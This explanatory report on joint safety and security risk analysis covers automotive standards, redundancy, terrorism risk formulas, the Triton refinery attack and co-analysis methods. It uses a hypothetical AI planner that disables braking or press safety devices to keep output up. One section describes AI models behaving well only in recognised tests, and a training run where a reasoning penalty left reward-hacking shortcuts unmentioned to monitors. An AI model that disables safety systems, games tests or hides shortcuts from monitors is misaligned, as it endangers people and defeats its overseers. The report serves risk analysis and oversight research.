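The risk values come from the matrix that *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the team can use the highest feasibility among them, which here gives a risk of 5.

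Publishing the method raises the risk from 3 to 5, although the car has not changed. Breier and Hou scored a hardware attack that disturbs a chip with an electromagnetic pulse while the chip checks a software update. Its feasibility rating also varied, covering all four levels depending on what attackers already knew and how freely they could reach the chip. For an impact rated major, the risk ranged from 1 to 4.

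The two simpler methods are more stable, but they can badly underrate an attack by an insider. One bases feasibility only on the attacker's route: high for an attack over a network, medium from an adjacent network, low if it needs local access, and very low if it needs physical access. If the technician has to work on the brake controller itself, the feasibility drops from high to very low and the risk from 5 to 2, even though handling the controller is part of the technician's job.

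The other method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software flaws. It multiplies four values and a constant:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack's route, C for its complexity, P for the privileges it requires and U for whether it needs another user's help. Physical access sets V at 0.20, and the other three values multiply to at most 0.556. E therefore cannot exceed 0.91, and any result up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou observe that a chip with an open test port therefore gets the same rating as a well-protected one.

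Della Monica, Munjal and colleagues (2025), in *Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment (TARA) Analysis of an Autonomous Emergency Braking*, chose the route-based method because they lacked a detailed design. They identified 99 threats to an emergency braking system and classed 4 per cent as critical. One was a fake radar signal that makes the car see an obstacle that isn't there or miss a real one. They proposed protections for high and medium risks and accepted the rest, so a threat's score could determine whether anyone acted on it. Even this simple method leaves room for judgement. They rated tampering through the car's diagnostic port as an attack from an adjacent network, so tampering by a technician using that port would be rated medium instead of very low.

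None of the three methods takes the attacker's motive into account. *Threat Analyses and Risk Assessment in Practice*, by the certification company UL, says the standard "ignores the intruder and the possible motivation". Intent determines whether something is an attack, but it has no further effect on the risk value.

Other approaches do consider motive. EVITA, an earlier European project on car security, starts from attackers' goals, which Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe as ranging from insurance fraud and a hacker's reputation to terrorism. Della Monica and colleagues added an assessment of motive to their analysis.

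### Safety ratings borrowed from ISO 26262

Part 3 of ISO 26262, which contains the hazard analysis, is the only document that ISO/SAE 21434 lists as indispensable for applying it. A team must derive its safety impact rating from Part 3 and may reuse an existing safety evaluation. The four severity classes in ISO 26262, S0 to S3, correspond to the four impact levels in ISO/SAE 21434. Sini and Violante rated the collision with a stationary car S3, so a security team would rate the safety impact of an attack that caused such a collision as severe.

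The safety and security teams measure bodily injury on the same scale but consider different causes. The security team also counts damage that ISO 26262 leaves out, such as a stolen address book or a financial loss. ISO/SAE 21434 does not specify how to weigh such damage against injuries. Della Monica and colleagues used a formula that gives safety about three-quarters of the total weight.

A protection against accidental faults can still fail against an attacker, as with the checksum on the press's speed setting. Some car computers run each calculation on two processors and compare the results, which catches many random faults. Breier and Hou cite research in which deliberate disturbances defeated such computers that were certified to ASIL D, the strictest safety level. Equipment to disturb a chip's voltage costs tens of dollars.

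### Threats without a deliberate attacker

UNECE defines a threat more broadly than the standard defines an attack. A threat is a potential cause of an "unwanted incident" that may harm a system, an organisation or an individual. This definition includes no agent, and "unwanted" presumably means unwanted by the people responsible for the vehicle.

The list in Annex 5 includes many ordinary attacks, such as staff abusing their privileges or someone falsifying the brake settings. It also has a heading for "unintended human actions", which covers legitimate people who "unwittingly facilitate" an attack, for example when someone tricks an owner or maintenance engineer into loading malicious software, or when staff don't follow a security procedure. The required protections are giving each user as little access as possible and logging what people do with the security functions.

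Those cases still involve an attacker, but a few other entries don't. An administrator can share data by mistake, a cloud provider can lose it in an accident, and a car's new owner can find the previous owner's personal data still stored in it. All three concern information rather than physical harm, so Annex 5 goes beyond deliberate attacks mainly to protect data. For crashes, its entries mostly involve an attacker, even if an innocent person makes the attack possible.

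Annex 5 may also cover some of what ISO 21448 excludes as feature abuse. One entry describes using a magnet to fool a sensor on the gearbox. A driver who hangs a water bottle on the steering wheel to imitate a hand fools another sensor in much the same way. Under ISO/SAE's definitions, this driver counts as an attacker because he or she deliberately compromises the integrity of a signal. A security team might overlook such a driver, because no one has broken into anything electronically.

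### The five causes under ISO/SAE 21434

| Cause | Deliberate actions? | Does a person carry them out? | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure | No | No | None in practice; ISO 26262 covers it |
| Coding error | No | A person made the mistake | A weakness, and a vulnerability if an attacker could exploit it |
| Intruder | Yes | Yes | An attack |
| Insider | Yes | Yes | An attack, even with valid access |
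| AI planner | Only if a program can act deliberately | No | A threat scenario without an attacker |

The definition of a threat scenario, read literally, covers even the worn relay, because the relay is a potential cause of lost availability. But wear involves no deliberate action, so there is no attack path to rate. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a *weakness* as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", which covers the programmer's mistake. A weakness becomes a *vulnerability* only if someone can exploit it as part of an attack.

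### What an analyst could record about the planner

Suppose the planner runs in the car and switches off the emergency braking because it lengthens journeys. An analyst could record most of this within the standard's definitions. The asset is the emergency braking, the property is its availability, and the damage scenario is a collision. The cause, a valid command from the planner, completes the threat scenario because naming an attacker is optional. The team can then rate the impact as severe. The planner's unnecessary access to the braking and the goal it learned in training are both weaknesses.

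The attack path is harder to identify because ISO/SAE 21434 does not specify whose deliberate actions make up an attack. If a program can act deliberately, the planner carries out an attack but cannot be the attacker, because it is not a person, group or organisation. If a program cannot act deliberately, there is no attack, and the analyst has no attack feasibility to combine with the severe impact. The threat scenario would then lack the risk value that the standard requires.

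An analyst who accepts the planner's actions as an attack can score them. The planner needs less than a day, has unlimited access and uses no special equipment, so those three factors get no points. Even with the maximum for expertise (8) and knowledge (11), the total is 19 and the feasibility is medium. A high rating is more plausible, because the planner already has everything it needs. The rating measures how easily the planner could disable the braking, not how likely it is that training gave it a reason to.

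The company could work around the problem by recording a human hacker who takes over the planner and sends the same command. This fits every definition, but it may produce the wrong risk value. If the planner is well protected against intruders, the hacker's path could score 25 points or more, which makes its feasibility very low and the risk 2. The company might then reasonably retain the risk. That reasoning would be sound for hackers, but it wouldn't apply to the planner, which already has access to the braking. The workaround would help only if the company removed that access, since this would stop both the hacker and the planner.

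ISO/SAE 21434 covers the planner less well if it runs in a fleet operator's office. Teams may consider outside systems such as back-end servers, but the standard's requirements don't cover them. The car's interface with the office is still in scope, so a team could require the car to reject any outside command that disables the emergency braking.

UN Regulation No. 155 gives the analyst a stronger basis in both cases. It defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident, which includes the planner, and it requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover interactions with external systems and "any other relevant risk" besides those in Annex 5. The definition does not exclude a program acting on its own goals, although an approval authority could object that the regulation is about cyber-attacks, a term that UNECE uses without defining.

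### The second edition

The committee's plans for the next edition do not mention the definition of an attacker. Krzeszewski (2025), who co-convenes the joint ISO and SAE working group, set out the main decisions that December in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*. The scope and structure will stay the same. Systems outside the vehicle will remain excluded, but the new edition will clarify how they relate to the vehicle and refer to other standards for them. The group also plans more guidance and at least two worked examples.

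Krzeszewski listed only major themes, so the group could still amend a definition. Development was due to start in 2026 and to take more than three years. The wording that limits attackers to people and their organisations is therefore likely to remain current until at least 2029.

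## Why deliberate causes upset the estimation of risk

ISO/SAE 21434 rates how easy an attack would be, but not how often anyone will try it. Safety engineers work mainly with frequencies, such as how often a relay welds shut or how often a worker reaches under the ram of a press. Those figures are useful because a relay wears out regardless of what anyone wants. An adversary can choose to make the relay fail when somebody needs it. This is the practical reason to separate deliberate causes from others, however a standard words its definitions.

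### Two channels on the press

Suppose the press has two protective channels, each with its own sensor and relay, and either one can stop the ram. Each fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 demands, which is better than the strictest SIL target.

Engineers seldom trust that figure, because the channels usually share something, such as a power supply, a maintenance crew or a bad batch of relays. Suppose 2 per cent of each channel's failures come from a cause that takes out both. Then both fail together on 0.02 × 1/1,000 of demands, or about 1 in 50,000. Independent failures add only about 1 in a million, so shared causes account for about 95 per cent of double failures. Better relays or a third channel exposed to the same causes would hardly help.

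If someone who knows the design disables both channels, the press will certainly keep moving the next time a worker reaches under the ram. The figure of 1 in 50,000 was correct for a press that nobody interferes with, but it doesn't measure how often somebody will interfere. Raising the 2 per cent wouldn't fix this, because the right number would depend on who wants to disable the channels and what they know, and an engineer can't measure either by examining the press.

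The calculation also treats failures of the device as unrelated to demands on it, but the AI planner links the two closely. It destroys the device because the device often stops the press, which happens because workers often reach under the ram. The planner therefore has the strongest reason to destroy the device at the press where workers need it most.

### When a second device helps against an attacker

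Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that the value of redundancy against attackers depends on the attack, although people sometimes dismiss it as useless because whoever defeats one device can defeat an identical one. Their example is the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses and are meant to keep the service going as long as one survives. Wrecking all the buildings would take nearly 13 times the effort of wrecking one, and so would guessing a separate password for each server. But an attacker who finds a defect that all 13 share needs hardly any extra effort. If one corrupted server can mislead the others, the extra servers only give the attacker more places to start.

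Designers can respond by making the devices different. Littlewood and Strigini call it *separation* when designers merely isolate the devices from common causes, and *forced diversity* when they deliberately build them in different ways. In *tailored diversity*, they choose each device to be strong where the other is weak. How much any of this helps depends on whether the devices fail in the same situations. For two programs that watch a network for intruders, the formula is

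P(both miss) = a × b + c

Here a and b are the shares of attacks that each program misses. The covariance c is positive if they tend to miss the same attacks and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. If the misses are independent, c is zero, but a negative c is better.

Suppose each program misses 30 per cent of attacks. Half of all attacks are of type 1 and half of type 2, and the two programs' misses are independent within each type.

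| Pair of programs | Both miss type 1 | Both miss type 2 | Both miss, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each misses 10% of type 1 and 50% of type 2 | 1% | 25% | 13% |
| As above, but the second program has the weaknesses reversed | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Independence would give 9 per cent. The pair with opposite weaknesses does better than that, although its members are individually no better.

Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix of attacks. If they learn of the weakness and use only type 2, the first pair misses 25 per cent of attacks, while the second pair still misses 5 per cent. Tailored diversity therefore has an extra advantage against an adversary, because attackers gain less by choosing their attacks well. On the press, a mechanical latch with no network connection would be a tailored second channel. It might wear out sooner than an electronic one, but neither the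 remote intruder nor the planner could switch it off with a command.

### Can an attack have a probability?

Littlewood and Strigini think probability can apply to deliberate attacks. The attacker knows what is coming, but the system's owner doesn't and can't predict when the next intrusion will succeed. The two argue that "deliberate" describes how a failure is caused, but doesn't determine how failures are spread over time. They compare the objection that attacks are deliberate with an older one, that software failures were "systematic" and therefore had no probability. A program with a bug fails every time the same conditions recur, but nobody knows when those conditions will next occur.

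The chapter *The Notion of Security Risk* argues the opposite, by following a vulnerability through five stages:

1. Nobody knows of it.
2. Someone knows of it, but not which state of the system would cause harm.
3. Someone knows the harmful state, but not how to bring it about.
4. A method exists for bringing it about.
5. Someone has put that method in place, ready for use.

In the first three stages, harm occurs only as often as the system enters the bad state by accident. In the fourth, harm is far more likely, and its likelihood depends on whether someone has the motive, skill and access. In the fifth, it depends on someone's will and ability to act, which might be affected by a quarrel with a lover that morning. No engineering method can estimate that, so the chapter proposes rating how few barriers remain, much as attack feasibility ratings do.

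The two positions are closer than they look. Littlewood and Strigini treat probability as strength of belief for one-off events, and they limit their claim to *novel* intrusions, because attackers may exploit a known hole intensively until someone fixes it. They also accept that the amount of evidence varies, from plenty of data on vandalism by large crowds to almost none on a single attack by a hostile government. The remaining dispute is whether a belief about attackers belongs in the same calculation as a relay's failure rate. Such a belief can help an engineer choose between two designs, but it can't support a figure like 1 in 50,000 the way years of relay records can.

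Some engineers put both in one calculation anyway. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, model attacks on a car that arrive at the rate

λ(t) = α × t^β

where t is time, α sets the intensity and β how quickly the attacks speed up. With β = 1, the rate doubles whenever t doubles. They use a standard wear-out curve for the hardware and join the two with a *copula*, a function that lets the analyst set how strongly two uncertain quantities depend on each other. In their model, stronger dependence makes joint failure more likely and a timely software patch makes it less likely. They prove both results mathematically, but the proofs apply only to attackers who behave as the model assumes. One who waits for the patching team to go on holiday does not.

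### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a formula that looks like the one safety engineers use:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Security risk can be estimated by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds), and consequence (the loss if it does). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that this formula can misdirect spending on protection. One problem is that it multiplies the average of each term and ignores correlations between the terms.

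Suppose a depot is short of guards every other week. In those weeks, the chance of an attack is 9 per cent and the chance that it succeeds is 90 per cent. In the other weeks, the figures are 1 and 10 per cent. Multiplying the average chance of an attack, 5 per cent, by the average chance of success, 50 per cent, gives a weekly risk of 2.5 per cent. The true average is 4.1 per cent, because attackers prefer the weeks with few guards. A second depot with a steady 6 per cent chance of attack and 50 per cent chance of success has a weekly risk of 3 per cent. Multiplying the averages therefore ranks the second depot as more dangerous, although the first has the higher risk.

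Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that publishing an estimate can make it false. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they are probably too hard. The attacker therefore chooses the attack ranked third. If the attacker instead chose whichever attack was ranked first, a random ranking would be as accurate as an expert one.

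Secrecy doesn't remove the difficulty. In the paper's main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from its success to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. A defender using conventional analysis would predict plan B and defend against it.

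But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes, and the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker turns to A. The expected savings are then:

- Heavy defence against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives.
- Light defence against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

The better choice depends on what the attacker can learn, which the formula does not include. If the attacker can learn nothing more, defending heavily against B is the better choice.

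Brown and Cox also claim that the defender's risk is lowest if the attacker can investigate both plans fully, since the chance of any attack then drops to 72 per cent. This seems wrong on their own numbers, because all of those attacks would succeed, which makes the chance of a successful attack 72 per cent. An attacker who can't investigate always attacks but succeeds only 60 per cent of the time.

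Past data can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox invent a record of attacks in which the defender sees only the bottom row:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for each kind of attacker, but A looks four times as dangerous only because elite attackers mostly used it. If the defender strengthens protection against A and the attackers switch to B, a larger share of attacks will succeed.

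Barry Ezell and colleagues, whose 2010 article Brown and Cox were answering, defend the formula, calling expected loss "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that an alternative would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answer that analysts can't take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They also cite research by Philip Tetlock in which experts' predictions of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses.

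The counterexamples show that the formula is not valid in general, but not how often it misleads in practice. A defender with a limited budget still has to rank the risks somehow. The National Academies cited Cox's paper in their advice to the department and said that such pitfalls are sometimes minor and sometimes might invalidate the results.

Cox also wanted to keep using calculation. His alternative, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, is a two-level model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence for which that response is least bad. Where the attacker's knowledge is uncertain, Brown and Cox recommend minimising the largest expected loss over all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. Both methods rank options without needing a single figure for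 the probability of an attack.

### What a clean test record proves

Testing seems to avoid these problems, because a tester can observe what a device does without knowing why. If a device meets n independent demands without failing, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 with this confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure, because 0.999 to the power of 2,995 is about 0.05. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000,000 takes about three million.

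This reasoning assumes that the device behaves the same way in tests as in service. Even ordinary software can violate that assumption. The programmer's mistake in the running example disables the device only after a restart, so a million trials without a restart would miss it, but testers can expose it by restarting the device during testing.

It is harder to fix the tests if a program behaves differently because it is being tested. Suppose the planner recognises a share d of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the rest, it misbehaves as often as it would in service, at a rate q. The tester observes a failure rate of (1 − d) × q, so 2,995 clean trials show only that q is below 0.001/(1 − d):

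| Share of tests the planner recognises | What 2,995 clean trials show about its rate in service |
|---|---|
| None | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | Below 1 in 100 |
| 99% | Below 1 in 10 |
| 99.9% | Nothing |

More trials would tighten each bound, but the tester would need to know d, and the trials themselves don't reveal it.

### Do AI systems adapt to checks?

AI developers have begun to treat deception by their own models as a real possibility. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* describes tests of two abilities a model would need to deceive its developers: working out what situation it is in, and reasoning about how to get round oversight. The paper argues that a model that fails these tests very likely could not carry out such a deception in use, and applies this argument to the Gemini models of the time. The argument is closer to an attack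 feasibility rating than to a failure rate, because it concerns what the model can do and requires no estimate of how often it will do it.

Anthropic (2025) combined both kinds of argument in a pilot risk report on its own models. It claimed that the models were weak at deception on complex tasks and lacked consistent dangerous goals, and it examined whether deception could have distorted the evidence for each claim. It also said that it lacked high confidence that its tests had drawn out the models' full abilities. An argument from inability depends on tests doing this, because it fails if a model can do more than it showed.

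The argument also weakens as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, based on the institute's tests of models before release. Developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. The agent and its monitor are in effect two protective channels, so Littlewood and Strigini's formula applies. If both run on the same model, the same cases may well be hard for both, which would make c positive.

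A training run at Google gives figures for how a check can lose its value. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Such shortcuts are the reward hacking that TR 5469 treats as a safety risk. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and not part of any released model. Google compared its start with its end:

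| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty likely caused the drop.

Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If the 26 per cent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. These results come from one small run, and a solution's features are only a rough guide to whether it contains a shortcut. A relay, by contrast, wears out at the same rate whatever the inspector writes down. Dragan and Popa cite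 the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Some evidence is reassuring. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The simplest explanation is that the developers have made progress. How far the results carry over to ordinary use depends on d, the share of tests that the models recognise as tests.

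### Selection without a plan

The Google run does not show that the model set out to hide anything. Training reinforces whatever scores well. At the start, the model already left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned, perhaps because it happened to write less. The penalty lowered the score of the shortcuts it did mention, so training made unmentioned ones more common. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way, without any intent.

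A small advantage in each round of training would be enough to raise the share of silent shortcuts from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. That rise multiplies the odds that a shortcut is silent by about 4.5, which would take 152 rounds if each round raised the odds by 1 per cent. Google's figures fit this account at least as well as one in which the model understood the penalty and concealed its shortcuts on purpose.

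The penalised reasoning is now less useful to the tester who relied on it, whichever account is right, but the accounts differ in what other tests can show. Selection acts only during training. Once training stops, a model without a plan responds to each situation in a fixed way, so a new test that played no part in training can measure how often it takes shortcuts. A model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour to pass them could pass the new test too.

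### Where the planner falls

Engineers can copy the AI planner and run it thousands of times in the same situation, as they can with a coding error but not with a burglar. If its behaviour is stable, they can estimate how often it interferes with safety devices. However, if a thousand plants use the same planner, their protective devices are all exposed to one shared cause of failure.

The planner affects redundancy as the intruder does. It could disable both channels for a single reason, as with the two measures on a nuclear weapon, so neither 1 in 1,000,000 nor 1 in 50,000 applies to it.

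If a planner has only learned to switch off one device, it will be harmless once engineers move that device out of its reach. But a planner that searches for ways to keep output up will search again, and may next find a way to disable the second device. It only has to try another route when one is blocked, which requires neither malice nor awareness of being tested. Brown and Cox's warning applies almost unchanged to such a planner, because engineers who strengthen one device alter the chance of losing the other and so can't estimate the two risks separately.

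## Engineering safety and security together

On the evening of 4 August 2017, safety controllers shut down equipment at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor, according to E&E News. Intruders had installed malicious software, later called Triton, on the controllers, which correspond to the protective device in the running example.

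### How Triton reached the safety controllers

A safety controller watches an industrial process for dangerous conditions and shuts it down without waiting for a person. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the attack:

1. By May 2017, the intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall.
2. Around 29 May, they used stolen administrator passwords to reach an engineering workstation in the plant's control network.
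3. On 2 June, they accidentally shut down one safety controller. The refinery stopped for a week, and engineers blamed a mechanical fault.
4. For two more months, they tested their programs on the network.
5. On 4 August, six controllers shut the plant down because the code in their redundant processors failed a comparison check. The plant lost ten days of operation and about $938,000 in revenue.

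The malware gave the intruders remote control of the safety controllers. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis, points out that this harms nobody by itself, because a safety controller doesn't run the process. Similarly, the press without its protective device injures no one until somebody reaches under the ram. To cause an explosion, the intruders would also have had to disturb the process, and investigators believed they had enough access to do so.

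The plant shut down because the malware had bugs, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Redundant processors mainly guard against faults, much as the checksum on the press's speed setting guards against noise. The comparison between processors caught this attack only because the attackers had made a mistake. ICS-CERT warned that the attackers might since have fixed the mistake.

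Neither discipline recognised the attack in time. The manufacturer's specialists treated the June shutdown as a malfunction. They tested the controller on site and in their laboratory, found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. Security staff also had chances to notice the attack. Idaho National Laboratory lists 41 traces that the intruders could have left before the August shutdown, and rates 14 of them as relatively easy to notice. Nobody connected such traces with the controller that had stopped in June.

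The intruders also depended on a lapse in procedure. E&E News reports that they could overwrite only controllers whose key switch somebody had left in the "program" position. With the switch in that position, a safety engineer might worry that a colleague could change the program by mistake, while a security engineer might worry that an intruder could change it on purpose.

BSI's *Technical Guide* (2025) consists of 24 cards, each about a mistaken assumption in safety or security work. One card, on the belief that an attack will be obvious, advises responders to investigate fault, failure and malicious action in parallel until they have resolved the matter. At Petro Rabigh, that would have meant searching the network in June.

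### A door that must open and stay shut

The refinery's safety depended on its security, which is one of four relationships that Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, take from Kriaa's work:

- *Conditional dependency*: one property requires the other, as at the refinery.
- *Mutual reinforcement*: a measure for one also helps the other, as when a message authentication code catches electrical noise.
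- *Antagonism*: the requirements conflict.
- *Independence*: neither affects the other.

The classic case of antagonism between safety and security is a locked door, which helps keep burglars out but may stop people from getting out in a fire.

Suppose the door is locked for a share x of the time. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire with somebody inside, and a 1 in 10 chance that a burglar tries the door. If neither event depends on whether the door is locked, the yearly chances are:

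- Somebody is trapped: 0.001 × x
- A burglar gets in: 0.1 × (1 − x)

Keeping the door locked at all times reduces the chance of a burglary to zero but leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of trapping someone. Keeping it open removes the risk of trapping someone but leaves a 1 in 10 chance of a burglary. No value of x makes both chances zero.

A better lock can avoid the choice between safety and security. US workplace rules require that employees be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times without a key, but OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* allows a panic bar that locks only from the outside, so people can leave but burglars can't get in. The conflict arose because the original requirement treated "locked" as a single property, when the door could be open in one direction and locked in the other.

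Some doors have electronic locks that control people leaving as well as entering. Security Management's *Don't Lock in Fire Code Violations* (2005) explains that most of the rules for these locks require them to release when the fire alarm or sprinklers activate. If the release also opens the door from the outside, a burglar has a new way in. If each fire keeps the door unlocked for an hour, the chance that a burglar happens to arrive during that time is roughly 0.001 × 0.1 ÷ 8,760, or about 1 in 90 million a year. But a burglar who can set off the alarm doesn't have to wait for a fire, so the chance could return to 1 in 10.

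The designer could make the lock wait for a second detector to confirm the fire, but the lock would then release more slowly in a real fire. The Fire Science Show's *Integrating Fire Safety and Security Objectives with Stewe Gwynne and Aoife Hunt* (2024) discusses the same problem on a larger scale, where attackers use a fire as a decoy or a weapon and adapt to the building's response.

A lock that works as designed can also protect an attacker who is already inside. A locked cockpit door keeps hijackers out. According to The Conversation's *Germanwings flight 4U9525*, crew outside can request entry with a code, but the pilot inside has to confirm it. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

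Other conflicts appear only after something has gone wrong. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) cites an outage at Facebook in which a security response stopped engineers from repairing the fault remotely, so someone had to go to the equipment in person. Control Global's *The clash of safety and security* recommends a default rule for unforeseen conflicts, since an operator may face one in the middle of the night. *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, traces some conflicts over car brakes to an earlier stage, when separate teams carry out the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434.

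### The protected environment of IEC TR 63069

IEC's guidance for industrial plants keeps the two disciplines separate but gives them an order of work. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), better known as IEC TR 63069, explains how to use IEC 61508 together with the IEC 62443 security series. It is a technical report, so it offers advice rather than requirements. Its central idea is a *security environment*, an area in which security measures protect the safety systems from threats. In outline:

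1. Security engineers assess the threats and choose measures to protect the area.
2. Safety engineers do their usual analysis and design inside it, on the assumption that those measures work.
3. Both teams check that the security measures don't interfere with the safety functions, and analyse the trade-off if they do.
4. Both prepare for incidents and revisit their work when the threats change.

The safety and security risk assessments remain separate parts of a higher-level assessment. IEC also divides human acts between the teams, placing reasonably foreseeable misuse under safety and the prevention of malevolent and unauthorised actions under security. IEC 61508, however, includes both kinds of act in the hazard analysis.

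This arrangement lets safety engineers keep using their failure rates. Inside the protected area, the figure of 1 in 50,000 for losing both channels on the press still applies, provided that nobody inside wants to disable them.

BSI doubts that such an area can last. Its guide describes a model in which a safety system stays static behind an "adaptive security shield", and concludes that this model "cannot be effectively realized". Assurance of a safety system is valid only while the system stays the same, whereas software has to change to remain secure. On another card, BSI rejects the idea of a perfect boundary with every dependency inside and every adversary outside, because all software relies on suppliers whom the owner doesn't control. The guide still lists IEC TR 63069 as a useful reference, so BSI seems to be criticizing reliance on the shield alone.

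The AI planner exposes the same weakness. It has valid access and works inside the protected area, where the safety engineers have assumed that nobody is trying to defeat their devices. The arrangement would protect against the planner only if the security engineers treated a trusted program as a possible source of unauthorised actions.

A companion specification, IEC TS 63074, deals with the control systems that keep machines safe, so it is the closest match for the press. According to BSI's description of its scope, it focuses on "intentional malicious actions" and excludes intentional hardware manipulation and physical bypass. It therefore covers the intruder. It also covers a technician with a grudge who disables the device through its software, but not one who bridges its contacts with wire. The planner's act is deliberate but not malicious, so it falls outside the focus, though the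 scope does not expressly exclude it.

### SAHARA: threat ratings in the vehicle hazard analysis

Several methods put accidents and attacks into one analysis. SAHARA, which stands for security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment, extends the vehicle hazard analysis of ISO 26262:

1. The team rates hazardous events for severity, exposure and controllability as usual.
2. It goes through each component with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege.
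3. It rates each threat by the resources and know-how an attacker needs and by how serious the result would be.
4. It combines these ratings into a security level, which is higher for serious threats that take little effort.
5. It returns any threat that could endanger people to the hazard analysis, which may then include hazardous events that the safety engineers had missed.

Suppose a garage technician could disable a car's emergency braking with an ordinary diagnostic tool. The attack needs few resources and moderate knowledge, and it could kill someone, so the threat's security level is high. The fifth step then links the threat to the loss of emergency braking, which the safety team has already rated. That rating doesn't change, but the team now has a reason to protect the diagnostic port that the safety rating alone didn't provide.

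The planner would also get a high security level, since it needs no extra tools or knowledge. But the team first has to think of the planner as a possible attacker, and STRIDE mostly prompts people to look for outsiders. The planner uses its own identity and existing privileges. "Denial of service" describes the effect of its command on the braking, but is unlikely to make anyone suspect the car's own planner.

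### FMVEA: attack modes beside failure modes

FMVEA stands for failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis. It builds on an older method in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out what happens next. The steps are:

1. Divide the system into components.
2. List each component's failure modes and, beside them, its threat modes, meaning the ways an attacker could misuse it.
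3. Trace the effect of each mode and rate its severity.
4. Estimate the likelihood of each failure from its cause. For a threat, rate the attacker's motivation and abilities and how exposed the system is.
5. Combine severity and likelihood, and rank failures and threats in one list.

On the press, the list might look like this:

| Component | What goes wrong | Type of mode |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | Its contacts weld together | Failure |
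| Device's program | It stays inactive after a restart | Failure |
| Network connection | It passes on an intruder's command to disable the device | Threat |
| Maintenance account | A technician uses it to disable the device | Threat |
| Planner's account | The planner uses it to destroy the device | Unclear |

The effect is the same in every row, since the press keeps moving when a worker reaches under the ram.

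An analyst who treats the last row as a threat can at least record a motive in FMVEA, though ISO/SAE 21434 has no place for one in its risk value. The production lost to the device's frequent stops would be a reasonable entry. But FMVEA considers one cause at a time. The Triton intruders needed a firewall, a password, a workstation and a key switch, and the first three would each have looked fairly harmless to someone studying only the safety controller.

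### Trees that combine faults and attacks

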